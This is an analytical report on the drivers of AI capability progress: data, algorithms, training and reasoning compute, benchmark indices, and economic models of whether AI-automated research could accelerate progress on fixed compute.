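Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that better training data has been the most important improvement, and that the usual division into compute and algorithms hides it. Alibaba's 2025 model Qwen3 has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but performs far better, which Millidge attributes almost entirely to its data. Llama 2's training data was mostly loosely filtered web pages, while Qwen3's also included large amounts of AI-generated mathematics, code and exam-style questions. Developers also pay experts to write examples, and the data-labelling companies Scale AI and Surge AI each had revenue of around $1 billion.

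On this view, some of the measured progress is like that of a student coached for an exam, who really does get better at the tested subjects but not necessarily at anything else. Millidge based the argument on experience, not detailed measurements, and proposed testing it by training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same compute.

For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, chose one published model recipe and one public collection of text. They then trained models on different combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Replacing the 2019 data with the 2025 data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, while replacing the model recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two-thirds of the two gains combined.

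When Patel and Han changed the data and the model together, compute needs fell by 1.57× a year, or about 15× over the six years. Multiplying the separate gains would give 44×, so data and model improvements overlap to some extent, as the components did in the Gundlach experiments. Any split of the gains between them is therefore approximate.

The result supports Millidge for small models, but it may not apply to large ones. Patel and Han suggest that small models benefit most from careful selection because they have little capacity to spare, while a large model can learn something even from poor text. They also point out that much research on model design aims to make larger training runs possible, and a comparison at fixed compute does not measure that benefit. However, their experiment covers only the selection of public text and leaves out the synthetic and expert-written data that Millidge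 emphasizes.

Gains from data can also depend on scale, and can even reverse. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, compared a sample of unfiltered web text with five filtered versions of it. The filtered versions did better at low compute, but the unfiltered text beat all five when models had at least 330 million parameters and trained for long enough. The models had to read the same small sample many times, which hurts the filtered versions most because they contain less text. For a collection of 240 trillion tokens, the researchers predict that removing a standard filter could start to improve results at about 10³⁰ FLOP, or 2,000 times the compute of Grok 4. Filtering therefore probably still helps today's largest models, though perhaps by less than small experiments suggest.

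Better data and scale-dependent algorithms probably both contribute to the efficiency gains. Epoch AI observed in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do. But some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast progress, so distillation and synthetic data can't explain all of the gains.

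In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes also gives data a large role. He guesses that the 100-fold saving between GPT-2 and nanochat, after allowing for cheaper hardware, consists of 8× from better data, 5× from better learning algorithms and 2.5× from more efficient use of hardware.

### Does Amodei's "4× a year" count hardware twice?

Dario Amodei guessed in 2025 that innovations improve efficiency about 4× a year. That would compound to about 16,000× over seven years, which looks hard to reconcile with these small gains. Byrnes estimates that, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, improvements to the core learning algorithm have raised efficiency less than 10× since 2018. He suspects that much of the rest is engineering work whose benefits also appear in the figures for compute or hardware.

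If the earlier utilisation example happened with each year's new cluster, a company could count a 1.5× gain every year. Removing that gain alone would reduce a 4× annual rate to about 2.7×. New chips create a similar problem. Suppose a chip can run faster with less precise numbers, and engineers adapt the training method so that a model still learns well. If this cuts costs by 1.3×, the company may credit its engineers with a saving that an outside analyst has already counted as better hardware.

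One of several objections from readers was that Amodei gave 4× as the current rate, not an average since 2018. Amodei wrote that a 2020 paper by his team had estimated 1.68× a year and that progress had probably sped up since then, which supports the objection. Byrnes changed his wording but still doubts that progress was much slower in 2020, when there were more easy improvements left to find.

Another objection was that Amodei may have included better data, which would make 4× much easier to believe. Byrnes thinks Amodei's wording points to architecture and hardware efficiency instead. A third reader listed 15 techniques from recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues hadn't tested. One of the researchers replied that their study covers only the period up to 2023, so it can't rule out faster progress since then.

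The same reader collected published utilisation figures from 2019 to 2025, which ranged from 30% to 55%, so higher utilisation can't have contributed much to efficiency. But the figures are consistent with Byrnes's idea that engineers work hard just to keep utilisation from falling. Amodei didn't explain how he arrived at 4×, so we can only guess whether he counted that work. His figure is weak evidence for any particular rate, and multiplying it by the growth in compute could count some gains twice.

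### Why the simple product misleads

If efficiency gains depend on scale, the efficiency term in the formula for effective compute is no longer independent of the other two. For example, the developer in the table above increases its compute 5× a year, while its efficiency, measured against LSTMs, grows 1.87× a year. The logarithmic method would attribute 28% of the growth in effective compute to algorithms, even though nobody has improved an algorithm since the switch. It would also imply that progress could continue at 1.87× a year if spending stopped growing, when it would actually stop.

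*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates the difference with an extreme alternative. In the simple model, capability is A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. The alternative is:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here, better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to use them. With A = 100 and T = 10, capability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 changes nothing, but then doubling T to 20 raises capability to 400.

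The *Rosetta Stone* study makes the simple model's assumption in a different form. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes innovations raise capability by the same amount at every level of compute. If innovations also change how quickly capability rises with compute, a single yearly rate of algorithmic progress can't describe both small and large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, algorithms may have cut compute requirements by only about 20× in total, less than the 32× that Moore's law would give in ten years.

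Forethought concludes that capping the size of training runs would slow AI development more than a steady 3× annual efficiency gain suggests, because many improvements would help less below the cap. The fast catch-up rates described earlier are a reason to be cautious about this conclusion, since small models can also benefit from distillation and better data.

Even if past efficiency gains depended on scale, that also doesn't prove that future gains must. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scales because they expected compute to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that suit smaller runs, as academic researchers already do. The speedrun's 1.6× a year shows that such methods exist, but nobody knows how much progress a determined search at a larger fixed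 scale would make. The answer affects whether automated AI research could speed up progress without more compute.

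## How much of the growth in frontier capability is due to each driver?

Researchers can now measure fairly well how much the best models have improved. It is much harder to estimate how much each driver would have improved them on its own, because developers usually change compute, algorithms and data together. One detailed study attributes 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute, but its data end in March 2025, and capability has since risen much faster than known training compute.

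### How much have the best models improved?

A model that scores 90% on an easy benchmark may be weaker than one that scores 30% on a hard one. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) allows for this by estimating the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark at the same time. Ho and colleagues, who developed the method in the *Rosetta Stone* study, assumed that:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

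C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and α determines how quickly scores rise from there. The researchers fit these values to all the known scores. They can then compare models that were never run on the same benchmark, if enough other models link the benchmarks. Epoch AI's published index draws on more than three dozen benchmarks and uses at least four scores per model. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

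Epoch AI fitted the trend of 14 points a year to 13 reasoning models that each set a record, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The slower trend of 6 points a year comes from ten models between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 173.4 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 169.8, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Extending the faster trend to that month gives about 168, so Fable 5.2 was almost five months ahead of it, though just inside the 90% range that Epoch AI's method predicts for the next record.

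METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures time horizons instead. It estimates how long skilled people take to complete various tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds in 50% of attempts. Ho and colleagues cite METR's finding that the doubling time of the best models' horizons may have shortened from seven months to four in 2024. Epoch AI found a smaller speed-up of 40%, which would mean doubling every five months. Time horizons and ECI scores are closely related, and the formula linking them in *Rosetta Stone* equates 14 ECI points a year with a doubling time of about four months. Four to five months is therefore a reasonable estimate of the current doubling time.

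Both measures may overstate progress in work outside mathematics and programming. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on the ECI, on time horizons and on an index of mathematics benchmarks. All three draw heavily on those two fields, where a computer can easily check answers. The paper found no speed-up on a fourth measure, a set of machine-learning tasks that allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, but this measure had little data from before reasoning models. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasts based on time horizons greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. Naam cites internal OpenAI data showing that the length of task that models completed with 80% reliability grew much more slowly from June to October than those forecasts implied.

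### A regression on 809 models

Mertens and colleagues, whose estimate of shared progress appears above, also used their 809 models to compare the drivers. Their equation is:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β × log₁₀ F + period + developer + remainder

Here y is a model's score on MMLU-Pro, corrected for guessing, and F is its training compute. The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score, which keeps predictions between 0% and 100%. The researchers split the dataset into three periods of nine months to a year. The period term is the same for all models released in the same period and measures shared algorithmic progress. The developer term measures a particular company's advantage, and the remainder is what the other terms don't explain about a model.

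The estimate of β is 0.79, so ten times as much compute would raise a score of 50% to about 69%.

Large companies train large models, so compute and developer partly explain the same differences in scores. How much credit each gets depends on which one the researcher considers first. A Shapley decomposition solves this by averaging each factor's contribution over every possible order. Suppose compute explains 40% of the variation when considered first, but adds only 20 percentage points when considered after developer. With just these two factors, its Shapley share would be 30%.

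Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in scores, developers and shared progress together explain 21%, and the remaining 47% is not explained by any of these factors. Among 122 models from major developers, compute's share rises to 45%. These figures describe differences between models, many of which came out at the same time, so they can't show what drove progress over time. Compute's share is large partly because compute varies so much between models. A model at the 95th percentile used 1,321 times as much as one at the 5th, while shared progress over the whole period was equivalent to only a 7.5-fold increase in compute.

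Mertens and colleagues studied progress directly by comparing the best model in their first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best in their last, GPT-4.5. They attribute 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's to compute. They also compared the first model to reach a score of 15% with the smallest model to reach it later. The next table breaks down the change in log-odds for both comparisons.

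| Source of the change | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Fixed score: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Remainder | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

In the first comparison, compute rose about 5,000-fold, which by itself would explain more than the whole gain. On a logarithmic scale, that increase is about four times as large as the 7.5× from shared progress. In the second, compute fell 50-fold and the score barely changed, so efficiency must account for the whole reduction in compute.

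Both results can be true because developers use efficiency gains in different ways. A developer that wants the best possible model combines better methods with as much compute as it can afford, and the growth in compute may contribute more than the methods do. One that wants a cheap model of a given quality uses better methods to reduce compute. However, the 50-fold saving counts only the compute used for retraining, not the compute used to train the larger model that Nvidia cut down to make Minitron.

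### How well does the frontier result hold up?

The 5,000-fold increase is hard to believe. Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5 came out 19 months apart, and at the usual rate of 5× a year, compute would have grown only 13-fold in that time. One reason for the difference is that Llama 2 70B wasn't really at the frontier. GPT-4 came out four months earlier, used about 26 times as much compute and scores 13 points higher on the ECI.

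The other reason is the estimate for GPT-4.5. OpenAI hasn't published the model's size or the amount of data it trained on, so Mertens and colleagues used estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai. These imply about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 20 times the higher of the two estimates given earlier and 60 times the lower.

As a check, the researchers repeated their analysis without the 16 models that relied on this website, which left DeepSeek-V3 as the best model in the last period. They still found that compute made the largest contribution. But their figure for DeepSeek-V3's training compute, about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, matches a calculation that counts all 671 billion of its parameters. Counting only the active parameters, as for DeepSeek-R1 above, gives roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

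These corrections have a large effect. The next table keeps the study's estimate of how much compute helps (0.79 for each tenfold increase) and changes only the compute figures.

| Final model and source of estimate | Compute relative to Llama 2 70B | Contribution of compute | Actual change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, Mertens and colleagues | 5,000× | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4.5, higher earlier estimate | 250× | 1.9 | 2.5 |
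| GPT-4.5, Epoch AI's list | 80× | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3, Mertens and colleagues | 80× | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3, active parameters only | 4× | 0.5 | 1.8 |

With the lower estimates for GPT-4.5, compute explains 60–75% of its gain over Llama 2 70B, compared with only about a quarter of DeepSeek-V3's gain. These figures are rough because correcting the data would also change the regression. The change would probably be small, since most of the 809 models are small open ones.

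Compute may also help large models less than the average suggests. Among the larger half of the major developers' models, a tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds by only 0.47, though that estimate comes from just 61 models. Using this estimate would reduce every contribution in the table by about 40%.

The choice of benchmark seems to matter less. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis on a mathematics benchmark, compute's share of the best model's performance was 75% in the first period and 73% in the last. They left out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because they had no data on the compute these models used to answer questions. Including them made frontier progress less dependent on training compute, but training compute remained the largest factor.

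### Separating compute from time

Even perfect compute figures would leave a deeper problem, which is that compute and algorithms have improved together. Suppose that training compute grows 5× a year, or 0.7 orders of magnitude, while the ECI rises by 14 points a year. Then:

14 = 0.7 × β + δ

In this equation, β is the number of points gained from ten times as much compute, and δ is the number gained each year from everything else. A β of 20 with a δ of 0, a β of 10 with a δ of 7, and a β of 0 with a δ of 14 all fit perfectly. A dataset of record-setting models can't distinguish between these pairs if the models' compute has grown steadily.

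Researchers therefore need models that differ in compute but not in date or method. Mertens and colleagues only partly achieve this by adjusting for release period and developer. The *Rosetta Stone* study comes closer with its Llama families. On that study's capability scale, the best models gained 0.55 units a year. Better algorithms and data account for 0.3 of those units, a little over half, which leaves a little under half for compute, far less than 80–90%. But the estimate for algorithms and data ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 units, so their share could be anywhere from 18% to 91%.

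Current ECI scores for the same families allow a similar check on individual models. Fitting a line through each of three Llama generations gives a gain of 8 to 13 points per tenfold increase in compute. The next table applies this to the frontier. Its last row compares the trend in record scores with the growth in the largest known training run, from Grok-3 to GPT-6 Astra.

| Comparison | Gain in ECI points | Growth in training compute | Points that compute would explain |
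|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | 11 | 3–10× | 4–13 |
| GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 | 12 | Very likely a decrease | None |
| Frontier trend, February 2025 to September 2026 | 22 | 2–9× | 2–12 |

Compute could explain between a third and all of the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, but it explains much less of the later gains. The upper figure of 12 points in the last row is for the longest and fastest plausible training run for Astra. The central estimate of Astra's compute gives only 2 to 4 points. All of these figures depend on the untested assumption that compute helps frontier models as much as it helped the much smaller Llama models.

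### What improved in 2025?

GPT-5 is the clearest example of progress without a larger training run. OpenAI used more post-training on a smaller model. The Llama figures suggest that scaling alone would have required 10 to 34 times GPT-4.5's compute to achieve the same gain.

OpenAI has since published data that help separate post-training from pre-training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports the pre-training loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured the loss before any post-training, on code from its own software that the models hadn't trained on. Reinforcement learning happens after this measurement and so can't affect it, as Kaplan also points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

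Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Over the same period, the ECI scores of OpenAI's models rose from 126 to 153. Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from the larger size of GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

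That may understate the role of pre-training. A developer can use better algorithms to reach the same loss with a smaller model that costs less to run, in which case a flat line hides real improvement. Pachocki also argues that post-training mostly draws out abilities that pre-training has already created. GPT-4's productive use of step-by-step reasoning motivated OpenAI to develop reasoning models. Without the earlier investment in pre-training, the same reinforcement learning might have achieved far less.

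Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of the measurements. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4, and the test set is small. The data also cover only one company and one kind of text.

Pre-training began to improve much faster in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 per year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 per year afterwards, about seven times as fast. OpenAI attributes this mostly to long-term investment in research and compute. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. On either account, compute and algorithms improved together in 2026, so the loss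 data can't show how much each contributed.

Better data probably contributed throughout. In the small pre-training experiments described earlier, Patel and Han found a larger gain from data than from model design. But post-training uses different data, such as problems with answers that a computer can check, and no comparable experiment measures how much this data has helped.

### Longer reasoning at the time of use

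A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it gives a final answer. Each token takes roughly the same amount of compute, so an answer with 10,000 tokens of reasoning takes about 100 times as much compute as a direct answer of 100 tokens. None of this counts as training compute, so a study that compares benchmark scores with training compute will attribute the benefit to better algorithms, even though the model used more compute to answer.

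Closely related models give a rough idea of how much reasoning helps. The next table uses Epoch AI's ECI scores.

| Less reasoning | More reasoning | Difference in ECI points |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, 133.1 | DeepSeek-R1, 139.7 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct (July 2025), 139.0 | Qwen3-235B Thinking (July 2025), 144.8 | 5.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (December 2024), 135.2 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (January 2025), 136.2 | 1.0 |
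| GPT-5, 150.0 | GPT-5 Pro, 150.3 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.5, 158.7 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.7 | 3.0 |

DeepSeek built R1 on the same pre-trained model as V3, so the 6.6-point difference is the combined effect of reinforcement learning and longer answers, not of pre-training. OpenAI's Pro versions mainly do more work on each question, and their gain is smaller because the standard versions already reason at length. Only the first two differences are clearly larger than the uncertainty in the scores.

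A single gain of about 6 points could explain a jump when reasoning models first appeared, but it couldn't keep the index rising by 14 points a year. Epoch AI found both a jump and a lasting acceleration, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as earlier ones. Developers must therefore have kept improving reinforcement learning, pre-training or data, or kept increasing the compute used on each question. Five of the 13 record-setting models behind the 14-point trend are Pro versions, which use more compute per question, so this increase accounts for at least a small part of the trend.

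Epoch AI notes that developers began using more reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more compute per question within the same few months. To separate their effects, someone would have to train versions of one frontier model with different amounts of reinforcement learning, then test each with different limits on reasoning. Developers may have done this internally, but public scores come from finished products that combine all three.

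### How much can be attributed to each driver?

For models up to GPT-4.5, training compute probably accounts for between a third and three-quarters of the improvement at the frontier. The estimate of 80–90% relies too heavily on doubtful compute figures. From early 2025 to September 2026, growth in the largest known training run probably explains less than a fifth of the improvement, and about half at most. Algorithms, data and longer reasoning must account for most of the rest, but how much each contributed can't be determined from public data.

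Total compute almost certainly matters more than these shares suggest. Developers need experiments to find better post-training methods, and OpenAI's spending on research compute nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025. Counting only the final run's compute attributes the gains from those experiments to algorithms. Investment paid for the experiments, researchers, training data and much of the compute that serves users. Nobody has estimated how much slower progress would have been if research budgets had stayed at their 2023 level.

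Exact shares would be misleading even with better data, because the drivers depend on one another. Suppose a larger pre-training run alone adds 5 points to a model's score, reinforcement learning alone adds 5, and doing both adds 20. Leaving out either one would lose 15 of the 20 points, so 75% of the gain could be attributed to each. A Shapley decomposition, which is a rule for dividing credit, would assign 50% to each, but a developer that left out the larger pre-training run would keep only 25% of the gain.

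## How do the drivers feed one another?

Better models earn more revenue, which pays for more compute. More compute lets researchers run more experiments and find better algorithms, which lead to better models. The models also do a growing part of the research. These loops run at different speeds, and most of the disagreement is about models doing research, because this could in principle speed up progress without new chips.

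### From revenue to compute

Customers pay for better models, and developers can use that revenue to order compute for larger training runs and more experiments. At OpenAI, the two sides of this loop, revenue and compute spending, have both been growing about threefold a year.

But the loop is slow, because chip makers have to produce the hardware and builders have to finish the data centres. Investors and lenders shorten the delay by paying for compute before the revenue arrives, as they did for Anthropic's data centres. Spending therefore depends partly on what they expect future models to earn, so a disappointing model could reduce it even while revenue was rising. Tadepalli considers hardware unlikely to be part of the loop over the few months or years in which AI research might suddenly speed up.

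### The research equation

Economists have a standard equation for how research effort turns into better technology, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Applied to AI, it is:

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of AI technology, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. R is research effort, which can come from people, AI systems and experiments. δ is a constant that converts effort into progress.

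λ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how well researchers can work in parallel. Two teams may try the same idea, or one may have to wait for the other's result. If λ is 0.5, it takes four times the effort to double the pace. This could matter a great deal once AI can supply millions of virtual researchers. A July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI* concludes that limits on parallel work could delay runaway progress even after AI has automated research.

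β measures how much harder new ideas are to find as technology improves. Researchers can make some gains only once, such as removing duplicated text from training data or correcting the Kaplan rule. Dividing the equation by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate = δ × R^λ / A^β

If λ and β are both 0.5, each doubling of technology, A, cuts its growth rate by 29% unless research effort also doubles. The ratio λ/β, called the returns to research, is the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

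Once AI does the research, growth depends on the returns to research. Suppose that doubling the quality of the technology also doubles research effort. If returns are exactly one, the extra effort just offsets the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas, and growth stays steady. Growth accelerates if returns are above one and slows, despite AI's help, if they are below one.

### Can progress accelerate on fixed compute?

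Tadepalli's 2026 study asks whether progress could keep accelerating with a fixed amount of compute and a fixed number of human researchers, a scenario known as a software intelligence explosion. Tadepalli separates two ways in which AI can improve as a researcher. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is the amount of work it does on those tasks with a given amount of compute. (Compute here means only what a developer uses to run AI researchers.)

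Progress accelerates only if efficiency and capability both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. With Tadepalli's baseline figures, an AI that could do half of all research tasks would raise research output at most about sixfold, however much compute it had. If only capability improves, the same compute has to cover more tasks, and the supply of AI labour doesn't grow.

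Each condition has its own returns, which must exceed one. For efficiency, Tadepalli divides the growth rate of efficiency by that of research staff. The two have grown about 2.5× and 2.4× a year, or in logarithms:

efficiency returns = 0.92 / 0.86 ≈ 1.07

The capability estimate takes more steps. Time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, a logarithmic rate of 1.93 a year, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to better software. To convert longer horizons into automated work, Tadepalli used the length of the tasks in METR's test suite. Each doubling of the horizon would automate about 60% of the work that still needs people, which corresponds to a factor of 1.31 in the formula. The last input, 0.39, reflects how far extra work on some tasks can make up for too little on others:

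capability returns = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.45

The 95% intervals are 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability, so either condition could fail. Both held in 49% of 200,000 simulations. Tadepalli warns that the 49% figure only reflects the ranges chosen for the inputs, so it is not the probability of an explosion.

The finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle is firmer. Its returns were the lower of the two in 80% of simulations, and uncertainty about how fast efficiency improves accounted for 45% of the uncertainty in the result. Progress accelerated in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Efficiency's returns would be about 1.3 if it grew 3× a year and 2.7 if it grew 10× a year. The 10× rate is a best guess for the cost of training models, though, whereas Tadepalli's model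 depends on the cost of running them.

Acceleration can also be very gradual. In the long run, each doubling of cumulative research multiplies the growth rate by 2^(r−1), where r is the lower of the two returns. If r is 1.07, the growth rate would rise by only 5% per doubling. If r is 2.21, the top of its 95% interval, the growth rate would more than double.

Tadepalli compares the efficiency result with earlier estimates by Ho and Whitfill, Davidson and Houlden, and Erdil and colleagues:

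| Estimate | Field | Returns | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli, 2026 | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues, 2024 | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

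Only one range lies entirely above 1. The data behind Tadepalli's own figure also come from different periods: the staff numbers mostly start in late 2022, and the main efficiency estimate starts in April 2024. A more basic problem is that the model leaves out the compute AI researchers would need to test their ideas, which could not grow on fixed hardware.

### Would a shortage of compute for experiments stop it?

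The answer depends on whether extra research labour can replace experiments. It might if more careful researchers choose better experiments or learn as much from small ones as from large ones. But they may eventually have to test each idea in a large, expensive run.

Economists measure how easily labour and compute can replace each other with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is the percentage by which a company increases its compute per researcher when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. If σ is above one, labour can largely replace compute, and returns above one are enough for acceleration. If σ is below one, fixed compute limits research effort, and progress could accelerate only if ideas became easier to find as technology improved. Whitfill and Wu (2025) consider this fairly implausible in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* If ideas did become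 easier to find in this way, a fixed number of human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, from the staff, wages, compute and compute prices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When they measured compute in FLOP, σ was 2.58, so labour could easily replace compute. When they instead counted experiments near the size of a frontier model, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all.

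The results differ because compute became much cheaper while frontier models became much larger. The price of a FLOP fell relative to researchers' wages, and companies spent a larger share of their research budgets on compute, as one would expect if compute could replace labour. But the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages, and companies kept spending more on such experiments, presumably because they had no good substitute for them.

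Neither estimate deserves much weight. Both rest on only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The ratio also conflicts with Epoch AI's finding that experiments used most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024.

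Even a middle position would make acceleration much harder. Suppose that σ is exactly one, that labour and experiment compute contribute equally to research, and that both have grown at the rate Tadepalli uses for staff. If their combined returns are 1.07, the returns to labour alone are about 0.5. With compute fixed, progress would then slow down.

Ho raises a different objection. The scale-dependence experiments suggest that AI researchers with fixed compute could invent many new algorithms but benefit little from them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* accordingly lists training compute and experiment compute as separate bottlenecks. One reply is that researchers might turn to methods suited to a fixed scale. Another is that the experiments didn't cover post-training, the source of much recent progress. Nobody has published comparable measurements of how post-training gains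 depend on scale.

Estimates also differ on how much faster researchers would have to work to double the overall pace of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses about five times faster, and takes the AI Futures Project's model to imply about eight times. Anthropic estimated roughly ten times the speed-up it had observed, which would be about 40 times if its staff were four times as productive. If progress rises as a constant power of research speed, each doubling of that speed would make progress 35% faster on the fivefold estimate, 26% faster on the eightfold estimate and 14% faster on the 40-fold estimate.

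Some evidence suggests that compute is scarce inside the laboratories. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that when the company restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons in August 2026, the compute allocated to them for reinforcement learning fell by 59% in a week. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed compute. OpenAI's researchers evidently had other uses for it, although this doesn't show how useful that work was. Ho and Whitfill have called for experiments to settle the question.

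### Models that join the loops

Several models combine these loops to simulate how AI might develop. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds*, like Cotra's forecast, starts from effective compute. In its model, as effective compute rises, AI automates more tasks in the wider economy and in hardware and software research, which makes investment more attractive and research faster. Davidson mainly asked how long it would take to get from AI that can do a fifth of cognitive work to AI that can do all of it.

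*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model, puts more emphasis on investment. Spending on compute leads to more automation, automation increases economic output, and the prospect of more output justifies more spending. The model calculates how much investment would be worthwhile, given the cost of expanding quickly. In early results, Epoch AI found that compute investment could exceed 10% of world GDP, about 50 times the level in early 2025. AI capital spending has since risen to nearly 1% of world GDP, although the two measures may not cover the same spending.

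The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) focuses on software research inside a leading AI company. It forecasts when AI will fully automate coding and when it will become much better than the best people at almost all cognitive work. In the model, faster coding lets the company run more experiments. AI also improves in "research taste", the ability to choose which experiments to run, so the company learns more from each one. Progress follows an equation like the one above. Taste matters in this model because it lets AI get more out of limited compute, an effect that Tadepalli's model counts only as extra efficiency.

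AI may become much more efficient even if these mechanisms are weaker than the AI Futures Project assumes. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) leaves out full automation of coding and superhuman taste. In most of its simulations, AI still becomes 1,000 to 10 million times more efficient by 2035. But the model assumes that compute keeps growing at current rates, so it doesn't show that software could accelerate on its own.

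### What the laboratories observe

OpenAI's researchers have rapidly increased their use of coding agents, AI systems that write and run software with some independence. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and one in ten used more than $7,000. Until June, agents worked fewer total hours than the research staff. By mid-August, they did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day a person worked. Experiments per researcher also reached a record, but OpenAI notes that its available compute had grown a lot as well.

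These figures measure AI use, and an agent that works for eight hours may achieve much less than a person would. Agents did very little high-level planning. In more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to step in at least once.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates how much of the company's research AI does. Anthropic divided its work on models into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time, and used internal records to rate how far AI had automated each one. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported that, by this measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic found no category in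 which Claude worked fully on its own. The 26% doesn't translate directly into faster progress, because the remaining work may be what limits the pace of research.

Google DeepMind examined whether AI progress had sped up and found no significant acceleration. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) describes the company's October report on its Gemini 4 Argon model. The report drew on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists. AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed human edits. An index based on 92 tests had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before. This 30% increase in pace was not statistically significant, but a few months of data could easily be too little to detect a real change of that size. Argon scored above the trend, which the company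 attributed to more investment and compute.

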